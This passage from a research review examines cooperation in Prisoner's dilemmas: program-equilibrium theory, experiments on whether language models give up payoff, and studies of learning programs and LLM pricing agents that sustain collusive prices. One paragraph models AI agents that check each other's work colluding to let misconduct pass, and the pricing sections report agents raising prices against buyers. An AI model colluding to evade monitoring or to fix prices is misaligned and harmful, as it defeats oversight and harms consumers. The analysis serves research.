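Most game theorists reject this calculation because the agent's cooperation may be good evidence that its partner has cooperated, but doesn't cause the partner to cooperate. Defection is still dominant because the partner will make the same choice whatever the agent does. Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence or causation should guide the agent's choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, which here is cooperating if s is high enough. Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best outcome, which is defecting.

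The comparison with students is also partly circular. It gives a reason to expect the same answer from both players, but if the correct answer is to defect, both will defect. Similar ability is even weaker evidence, and Barasz and colleagues describe Hofstadter's claim that it is enough as controversial, "to say the least".

The objection is much weaker when a designer writes one deterministic program and uses it for both players. The designer's choice of code then causes both moves, so even a causal decision theorist would write a program that cooperates. Exchanging source code has a similar effect for two separate designers, because each program's move then depends on the other designer's code.

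### Why keep the commitment?

Suppose a constrained maximiser has convinced its partner that it will cooperate, and the partner is now certain to cooperate too. The constrained maximiser can get 10 by defecting and 6 by cooperating. It adopted its disposition to cooperate in order to do well for itself, and that disposition has already secured the partner's cooperation. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out Gauthier's argument for why it should still cooperate. Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because agents who have it do best, and that once an agent has it, acting on it is rational too.

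Critics have been most sceptical of the second half of that argument. Being disposed to do something can benefit an agent even when doing it doesn't. For example, a disposition to retaliate regardless of the harm to oneself can be beneficial if it deters attacks. Gauthier also says little about how an agent would bind itself. If the agent can still reconsider when the time comes, a partner who knows this has no reason to trust it, so only agents that can't reconsider benefit from Gauthier's argument.

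A program may be able to commit itself to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that transparent agents may be better off with irrevocable "action protocols" than with intentions they can revise when they act. A program that cooperates on finding a proof will do so even if defecting would then benefit it more. But its owner might replace it after the other side has read it, so the players need a guarantee that the code they read is the code that runs. Whoever provides that guarantee enforces the agreement, much as a court would, so this view depends on institutions more than it first appears to.

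Commitment also makes it harder to say who is behaving responsibly. Once its partner has committed, the program turns down 4 points, which looks like a sacrifice. But the owner gave up nothing by choosing that program, because one that defected would have met defection. The program's move might therefore meet Deshmukh and Srinivasa's definition, which requires a more lucrative alternative, while the owner's choice of program might not.

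Franssen also argues that Gauthier's comparison of the two dispositions, which takes r as already fixed, suits only a single rational actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everybody is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, for example, constraint is the better choice only if more than a seventh of the population is already constrained. Below that, each newcomer does better as a straightforward maximiser, so constraint does not spread.

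Perfectly readable programs avoid this trap because q is zero. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including the length-limited FairBot, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. In most of them, FairBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a third program that cooperates with both. But the programs spread because successful ones were copied, so they were the rule-followers described in Franssen's objection.

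### Can real agents be read?

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single-round Prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They assume that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability and may have to carry out impossibly long computations. Duclaux and colleagues didn't run the proof searches in their own simulations, because these could also take impossibly long. Instead, they proved mathematically what the programs would do, though a few cases depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

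They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives probabilities for which of the eight kinds it is facing, and cooperates if enough of the probability falls on kinds it would cooperate with. Transparency ranges from 0, where the information is useless, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. In one series, programs that required 80 percent of the probability always ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 for programs that required 50 percent and 1 for those that required certainty.

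Such low figures are encouraging for cooperation, but here each program only has to work out which of eight known kinds it has met. A real agent could be any of countless programs, including some written to resemble a cooperative one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes, no pair of definite program choices can sustain mutual cooperation, leaving only mutual defection. For instance, testing an agent beforehand will not deter it from defecting in situations it can distinguish from the tests.

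Huang and colleagues suggest that agents inspect each other's source code before working together. This faces the same problem, because reading the code helps little if nobody can work out from it what the agent will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and language models, and hope that research on the internal workings of neural networks will help close it.

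### The same commitment between sellers

Two sellers could each submit a program that brings 3 units if it can prove that the other will also bring 3, and otherwise brings 4. Both programs would then bring 3, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Under grim trigger, a seller can punish its rival only in later rounds, but here the punishment comes in the same round, so a cartel can hold together even if the sellers meet only once and don't care about the future.

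Gauthier's inequality also applies to sellers. With their payoffs, and with constrained maximizers making up half the population, p must be more than 2.5 times q, which is slightly more demanding than the requirement with the standard payoffs. The equal split of 18 each is also fair between the two sellers, but the inequality has no term for the buyers.

Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's dilemma throughout as a model of collusion between AI agents that check each other's work and might agree to let misconduct pass. The finding that cooperation increases with transparency gives a designer who wants such agents to report each other a reason to limit what the agents can learn about one another.

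A seller's program could also refuse any arrangement that harms buyers. But buyers in this market have no way to reward that refusal, so a self-interested owner would have no reason to program it in.

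## Whether language models give up payoff in the Prisoner's dilemma

In each of the three accounts, a designer writes down the agent's objective or disposition. A language model's developer instead trains it on a vast amount of text and then adjusts its behaviour with further training, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it cooperates, and why.

### How often people cooperate

A meta-study by the economist Mengel puts human cooperation in one-shot Prisoner's dilemmas at about 37 percent, according to Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Binmore put the rate for first-time players at slightly more than half. The rate varies with payoffs and experience, so there is no single human baseline.

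When people play a fixed number of rounds, cooperation declines as the end approaches. Affonso gives a typical cooperation rate of 10 to 20 percent in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Public goods games extend the dilemma to a larger group by asking each player to pay into a common pot. In these games, people contribute about 38 percent of what they have.

Experimenters usually pay human subjects according to their points, but a language model receives nothing. It "gives up payoff" only by turning down points, or an advantage, described in its prompt.

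### Early experiments

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind trained agents by trial and error in two simple video games. In one, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. They fired more when apples were scarce, and agents with larger neural networks fired more often. In the other, two agents played wolves that earned more by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. Experiments on language models followed in 2023. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people usually do in a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues found that in repeated play, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once. Both models are now several generations old.

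### Three reasons to cooperate

A model might cooperate because it gives weight to the partner's payoff, as a transcended agent does. It might instead pursue its own payoff and expect the partner to cooperate in return in later rounds. Or it might reproduce what people write about such games, which includes much praise for cooperation and tit for tat. These explanations lead to different predictions in some situations.

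| Situation | Concern for the partner | Strategic reciprocity | Imitation of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no further contact | Cooperates if the partner gains enough | Defects | Depends on what the prompt resembles |
| Known last round | Continues to cooperate | Defects | May continue the pattern, or defect as textbooks predict |
| Cooperation made costlier | Cooperates less, even in one round | Cooperates less if future gains no longer cover the cost | Changes little if the game still looks familiar |
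| Partner known to cooperate whatever happens | Cooperates | Defects | Probably reciprocates |

Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because people have written down almost every way of playing the game. The best test is a game that looks like a Prisoner's dilemma but has a different correct answer.

An unconditional cooperator is a useful opponent only if the model knows its opponent will always cooperate. Otherwise even a selfish model has reason to cooperate until the last round, in case the opponent retaliates against defection.

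Well-chosen payoffs can separate concern for the partner from reciprocity. Affonso's study includes a standard version of the game, with T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a mild version, with 4, 3, 2 and 0. In both, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 1/2. But to cooperate with a cooperator in a single round, an agent must give its partner's payoff at least 2/3 as much weight as its own in the standard version, and only 1/3 as much in the mild one. A model that cooperated much more in the mild version would therefore seem to be responding to what its partner gains and loses. Affonso's headline rates pool the two versions with other games, so they can't be used to check whether any model did this.

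### Single decisions in realistic stories

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 490 Prisoner's dilemmas written as stories about risks from AI. In one story, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story describes the outcomes in words, and the same model decides once for each side.

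On average, the models cooperated in 47 percent of cases, ranging from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Little of this variation is due to chance. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on a sample drawn from all the games in their benchmark, 92 percent of the answers matched the model's majority choice.

A model may accept limits on weapons without caring about the rival state. It may want to protect the public in both countries, who would also suffer from an arms race, or its developer may have trained it to avoid escalation in general. The stories therefore test for something close to concern for collective welfare, including the welfare of people who aren't players, but they provide little evidence of concern for the partner.

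Cobben and colleagues also presented the payoffs without the stories. The models then defected about 91 percent of the time on average. The partner stood to lose as much as before, so a model that weighed the partner's payoff should have kept cooperating. For most of the models that had cooperated, the story seems to have mattered more than the payoffs.

The written reasoning of four of the models is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Across all the benchmark's games, appeals to total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the outcome was best for the group, and talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. This may only reflect differences between the models, if those that cooperate more also write more about welfare. A model's stated reasons may also not be what caused its choice.

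### Repeated play

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The prompts included the number of rounds and used neutral letters for the actions. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

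The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores on an index of competitiveness from 0.28 to 0.38. Their cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that models learn to compete from similar training text, while each developer's later training determines how much they cooperate. This is plausible, but comparing finished models can't establish it.

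The cooperation rates come from ten games, only four of which are Prisoner's dilemmas. The others include three public goods games, a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. In the harshest of the four dilemmas, T is 7 and R is 3, so the players' payoffs total 7 when one exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate. A model that maximised only the total payoff would defect against a cooperator there, which would lower its pooled cooperation rate.

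Affonso describes the developer as the main predictor of cooperation. This fits Anthropic's four frontier models, which all have cooperation rates between 69 and 71.5 percent. It fits the other large developers less well, since rates range from 1.5 to 54 percent across OpenAI's models and from 8 to 57 percent across Google's.

Even the gap between Anthropic's large and small models is partly due to the design. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40 percent of rounds, but it also played against models that nearly always defect. In the data on reciprocity, its opponents had cooperated in about half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.6. If Haiku had responded the same way to Opus's opponents, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time, compared with about 68 percent for Opus. This adjustment removes a little under half of the gap, although some of Haiku's opponents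 may have defected because Haiku did.

Seven of the models appear both in these games and in the stories of Cobben and colleagues.

| Model | One-round stories | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56% |

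The levels of cooperation aren't directly comparable, because many of the opponents in the repeated games defect. But the models' ranking also changes, which would be surprising if each had a single, stable willingness to cooperate. The two Gemini models cooperate mainly where a partner can repay or punish them, as strategic reciprocity predicts. The two small GPT-5 models and Llama cooperate when the story describes a danger to the public, but seldom when the choice is between two letters. Only the Claude models cooperate readily in both settings.

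### The last round

Affonso's round-by-round figures separate cooperation that depends on the future from cooperation that doesn't.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperate until there is nothing more to gain from it, so their earlier cooperation looks strategic. Opus 4.6 doesn't change its behaviour at the end, and cooperates far more often in the last round than people typically do. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may not have applied backward induction.

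Simple concern for the partner's payoff doesn't explain Opus 4.6's behaviour well either. It cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. In a single round of the standard game, cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight of 2/3 on the partner's payoff, but cooperating with a defector requires only 1/4. An agent that cared enough to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore cooperate with a defector too. In early rounds, Opus might defect to discourage its partner from defecting again, but it has no such reason in the last round. It seems to follow a rule of returning like for like even when the rule no longer increases its payoff. It could have acquired that rule from its developer's training or from the many texts that recommend tit for tat.

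In the most recent experiment, reported in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. Extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking the larger share. The models also received information about the partner's reputation and saw a picture of the partner's face after each round.

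With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, whereas both Gemini 3 Pro models that Affonso tested always defected in the last round. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this difference, but last-round defection is evidently not a fixed trait of these models.

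De Melo and colleagues point out that a partner who knows which model it faces can use these differences to time its own defection. It could safely exploit Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the last round, but would do well to defect a round earlier against GPT-5.2.

### Testing for imitation

De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperation is the dominant action and serves both players best. Both a selfish model and one that cares about its partner should therefore cooperate. The older models in the study (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o once explained that defecting again was safer because both players had defected in the previous round, which would be sensible in a Prisoner's dilemma but was wrong in this game. The newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated every time.

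The older models often failed to respond to changes in the payoffs, so their cooperation in the Prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of concern or strategy. The newer models evidently take the payoffs into account, but the harmony game can't establish what goals their choices serve. De Melo and colleagues call for harder tests before anyone credits the newer models with a deep understanding.

The newer models also cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners but only 18 percent with extortionate ones. The extortionate strategy is designed so that the other player earns more in the long run by cooperating, even though the extortionist earns even more. Models that recognised the strategy and cared only about their own payoff would therefore mostly have cooperated. The newer models often described their choices as tit for tat, which resembles the like-for-like rule that Opus 4.6 seemed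 to follow in Affonso's games.

### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent that thinks the game through will find that defection is dominant, so reasoning might make models less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* on four pairs of models, with 100 trials per model.

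Each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the partner, who would receive double. A player got 300 points for keeping while the partner gave, 200 if both gave, 100 if both kept, and 0 for giving while the partner kept. Whatever the partner does, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 100 and raises the partner's by 200, so an agent that values the partner's points more than half as much as its own should always give. Such an agent doesn't have to guess its partner's move, which makes this a cleaner test of concern for the partner than most versions of the game.

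| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% |

Cooperation dropped very sharply for OpenAI and Google, but the models in those pairs also differ in their training. The Claude comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning because it uses a single model with reasoning on and off, and cooperation fell by only 4 points. DeepSeek V3 almost never cooperated even without reasoning, so there was little room for R1 to cooperate less.

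The prompt also leaves some room for other explanations. It described future interaction as uncertain, so a model could have given its points in the hope of being repaid. It also always listed giving first. Models without reasoning may have favoured whichever option came first, as Cobben and colleagues found in coordination games, where shuffling the options lowered scores by about 10 points.

Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned, though in a public goods game. It contributed 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and 33 percent of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58 percent. But GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the original prompt contained no instruction to be selfish. In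 such cases, the reasoning added a new objective as well as helping the model pursue its existing one.

When groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less often as the rounds went on in these mixed groups. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games, including when players could pay to enforce cooperation.

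The effect largely disappears in Affonso's repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek R1 cooperated 37 percent of the time, slightly more than V3 at 31 percent. One would expect this if reasoning helps a model find the action with the highest payoff, because in a repeated game that action is often to cooperate.

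De Melo and colleagues found no general decline in cooperation either. The newer models, which all reason before answering, cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time, and the older ones between 43 and 57 percent. These averages depend heavily on the partners, half of whom were extortionate. The comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with everything else that changed between the generations, as they acknowledge. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, which they didn't ask of the older models in the main experiment. A better test would turn reasoning on and off in the same model and tell it plainly that there will be no further rounds.

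### Strategies written in advance

An experimenter can ask a model to write a complete strategy instead of asking it for each move. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. They prompted the models to favour either their own interests or the group's, using several synonyms for each attitude. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three group dilemmas, including a public goods game.

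Willis and colleagues then ran the programs against every possible history of play by three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude's group-minded strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time, GPT's 67 percent and Gemini's 39 percent. Their selfish strategies cooperated 8, 9 and 14 percent of the time, respectively. All three models evidently distinguished group-minded from selfish play, but these rates measure how the models interpret an instruction, not whether they would give up payoff without one.

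Models with similar cooperation rates can produce different results in a group. When every strategy in a 20-round public goods game was selfish, GPT's groups ended up close to the lowest possible total payoff, while Gemini's did fairly well. A developer can check for this before release by reading and running the strategy programs, which is harder with a model that makes a new decision each round.

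Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In the public goods game, groups of 4 achieved 65 percent of the possible gain in welfare, but groups of 64 achieved only 4 percent. This is partly because the game doubles every contribution and shares it equally among the group, so a player who contributes one unit loses a net 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. The selfish attitude dominated the larger groups in all three dilemmas.

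### Whether more capable models cooperate less

The evidence doesn't support the claim that cooperation generally declines as models become more capable. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and how well the group fared. In their Prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3 30B cooperated less than Qwen3 8B (13 percent compared with 27 percent).

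Newer models don't consistently cooperate less either. In Affonso's games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent for version 2.0 to 28.5 percent for 2.5 and 57 percent for 3. Neither trend holds for the developers' larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, up from 23 percent for GPT-5.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36 percent of the time, down from 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Each of these four rates comes from fewer than 100 trials.

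The clearest declines in cooperation are in one-shot games, where OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 cooperate less than the companies' ordinary models. Claude's cooperation drops only slightly, which suggests that reasoning doesn't have to cause a decline and that a developer's training can largely prevent one.

There is better evidence that newer models are more selective about when they cooperate. They recognise when cooperation is in their own interest, and cooperate readily with generous partners but seldom with extortionate ones. This makes an average cooperation rate harder to interpret. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has a high rate, although it may never have accepted a loss that it didn't expect to recover. Single-round games and known last rounds are therefore better tests of whether a capable model will give up payoff,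 preferably when the model has been told that its partner will cooperate.

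## Whether AI sellers compete or collude

Sellers that cooperate with each other harm their buyers, so experimenters usually hope that agents in a market will defect. Researchers have let simple learning programs and language models set prices and measured how far profits rise above the competitive level. In nearly all of these experiments, the agent's only goal was to make money.

### How a pricing experiment works

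Two or more agents each sell one product. In every period they set their prices at the same time, a formula determines how much each sells, and they see the results before setting their next prices. They can't send each other messages and usually don't know the formula. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose prices rather than quantities.

Many of the experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). The products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals keeps some of its buyers. Each unit costs 1 to make. If seller i charges pᵢ, its share of the potential buyers is

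**exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of exp((2 − p)/0.25) over all sellers)**

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, which becomes more attractive as prices rise. With two sellers, the formula gives these results.

| Prices | People who buy | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 94% | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 73% | 0.34 |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.93 | 84% | 0.41 and 0.20 |

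The competitive price is 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price is 1.93, which gives the sellers the highest joint profit. A seller whose rival charges 1.93 can earn more by charging less, so the sellers face a Prisoner's dilemma with many possible actions instead of two.

Researchers summarise an outcome with a profit index:

**Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

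The index is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the two-seller example, where these profits are 16 and 18, the index is 0.75 if one seller brings 4 units and the other brings 3. The seller who brings 3 earns only 15, less than under competition, even though the index suggests successful collusion. A low index can also mislead, because profits fall when prices rise above the monopoly level, so it can mean very high prices as well as low ones. Some researchers therefore use a similar index for prices.

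People collude less easily as the number of sellers grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory experiments from *Two are few and four are many*, by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which pairs of human sellers sometimes held output down but groups of four or more generally didn't. Undercutting is also more tempting in a larger group. In the market above, a seller can raise its profit by about 22 percent by undercutting a single rival that charges the monopoly price. With three such rivals, Lee (2026) calculates in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the seller can raise its profit by 70 percent, from 0.20 to 0.34.

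### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a program that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from experience. The program keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge after each possible combination of last period's prices. Each entry estimates the total profit from that choice, with later profits discounted. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on.

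After each period, the program moves the entry it just used slightly towards the sum of the profit it earned and δ times the highest entry for the situation it now faces. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new entry is 85 percent of the old one plus 15 percent of this sum. Nobody tells the program what a rival is or how demand works. Training can take a very long time because the researchers stop only when a program's preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

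The programs eventually earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and the two then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had thus learned, without being designed to, the kind of scheme that Harrington defines as collusion.

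### Strategy or faulty learning

Other economists doubt that such prices always reflect a strategy. Abada and Lambin showed that programs can appear to collude because they explored too little to learn that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends on the program's design, especially whether it learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. Lee reviews the dispute.

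Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied two programs playing a repeated Prisoner's dilemma. Both are "bandit" learners, named after slot machines. Each keeps an average of what each action has earned it and uses those averages to choose its next action. Neither program has information about the payoff table, the other player's moves or even the existence of a rival, so neither can have a strategy towards one.

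The two-seller example shows how they can still end up colluding. Suppose both programs choose between 3 and 4 units at random, independently of each other. Bringing 3 units earns 18 or 15 equally often, an average of 16.5. Bringing 4 earns 20 or 16, an average of 18, so both programs learn to bring 4. But if they always happen to choose the same number, neither ever brings 4 while its rival brings 3, which would earn it 20. Bringing 3 then always earns 18 and bringing 4 always earns 16, so both learn to bring 3.

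Douglas and colleagues call this matching of actions synchronicity. They prove that the programs never learn to collude if there is no positive correlation between their moves, so the result depends on how the programs explore.

- **Constant random exploration.** If each program keeps trying random actions at a fixed rate, both learn to compete in the long run.
- **No randomness.** If both use the same deterministic program, they make the same moves from the start and always learn to collude. One common example is UCB (upper confidence bound), which favours actions with a high average but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried.
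- **Exploration that fades.** The programs may learn either, depending on the payoffs and on chance.

When exploration fades slowly, Douglas and colleagues' approximation implies that when one program tries the cooperative action, the other does too about a quarter of the time. In the two-seller example, bringing 3 units then earns about 15.75 on average. As both programs settle on 4 units, the average for that action falls towards 16, which is still better, so they keep competing. With the standard Prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating averages about 1.5. Because the programs competed earlier, the average for defecting falls towards 1, so they will probably switch to cooperation.

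The programs don't have to be exactly alike to collude, either. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB programs different exploration settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. Firms also have a reason to avoid the programs that always compete, because those programs never stop trying random prices and keep losing money on bad ones.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found a similar pattern in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. They paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices, compared with 5 of the 7 pairings with UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum allowed.

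These results show that high prices don't require a strategy, though the programs of Calvano and colleagues may still have had one. Those programs could see the rival's price and responded to a forced price cut, whereas a bandit learner can't retaliate deliberately. Forbidding programs to react to rivals' prices, as some economists have suggested, would therefore prevent collusion that relies on retaliation, but not the kind that arises without it.

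The bandit results also show that the Prisoner's dilemma can mislead as a test of responsible behaviour. Two bandit learners can cooperate in every round though neither has any information about a partner. An experimenter who saw only their moves might think they cared about each other.

### Language models told to maximise profit

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the first experiment of this kind with language models. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. In each period, an agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, plus the plans and insights it had written the period before. It could learn about demand only from its results.

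*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reproduces the two prompts that Fish and colleagues compared. Both made the user's long-run profit the agent's top priority and asked it to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told the agent that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales.

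Over 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the profitability prompt, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The undercutting prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more, but agents with the profitability prompt already had this information. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

Fish and colleagues also looked for evidence that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. Plans to do so were more common with the profitability prompt. These plans might have accompanied high prices without causing them, so the researchers ran an experiment that could not be done on a human manager. They returned some simulations to an earlier point, replaced the agent's notes with text expressing concern about price wars, and ran them again. Prices were significantly higher than before, which is good evidence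 that the text affected them.

The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 predicted that an agent would cut its own price by only about 0.01 in the next period, and by about 0.02 eventually if the rival kept its price down. That response seems too small to deter a rival that knew about it, although the estimate comes from ordinary price changes rather than a forced cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected much stronger retaliation than they would have faced.

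Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same effect, but weaker. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profitability prompt and 29 percent with the undercutting prompt. The average price with the undercutting prompt was slightly below the competitive level.

Neither prompt mentions any duty to the buyers. An agent that raises prices as far as it can is doing what its user asked, and one that charges less because its prompt mentions sales volume is no more considerate of buyers. The experiments therefore measure how well a model can pursue profit without communicating with its rival. To test responsibility, they would have to give the agent a reason to consider the buyers' interests, such as information about what high prices cost them, while leaving it free to choose the more profitable price.

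### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how easily differences between sellers disrupt high prices. They used a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and told each agent how much weight to give future profits. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the agents' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
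|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one model less than half the other's size | 1.78 | 21% |

The first three rows fit the theory of repeated games, in which both sellers must be patient enough for threats to work. The fourth also fits, because a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. If the rival notices only half of all price cuts, the δ needed to sustain collusion in the two-seller example rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the better-informed agent first tried raising its price, got no response, and only then discovered that it could safely charge slightly less than its rival.

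When the models differed in size, the final price was almost the same, but they took more than twice as long to reach it. In the example run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers rises to five. They compare prices in every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and find them 36 percent higher with three sellers, 11 percent higher with four and 3 percent higher with five. But solving the same demand formula for each number of sellers shows that the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so prices are further above the competitive level than those percentages suggest.

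| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, possibly by luck, since language models tend to choose round numbers. Four sellers raised their prices by about the same percentage as two did. With five sellers, prices never settled, but even the lowest price in the final period averaged 15 percent above the competitive level. Beyond three sellers, adding more seems to make collusion harder, but five were not enough to restore competition.

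Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with GPT-5 Mini, using five runs per condition. Pairs of patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. If both charged exactly that, only 36 percent of people would buy anything, and each agent would earn about 0.24, barely more than under competition. Buyers would lose a great deal, and the agents would fail even at their own aim of making a high profit.

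### Markets with different models

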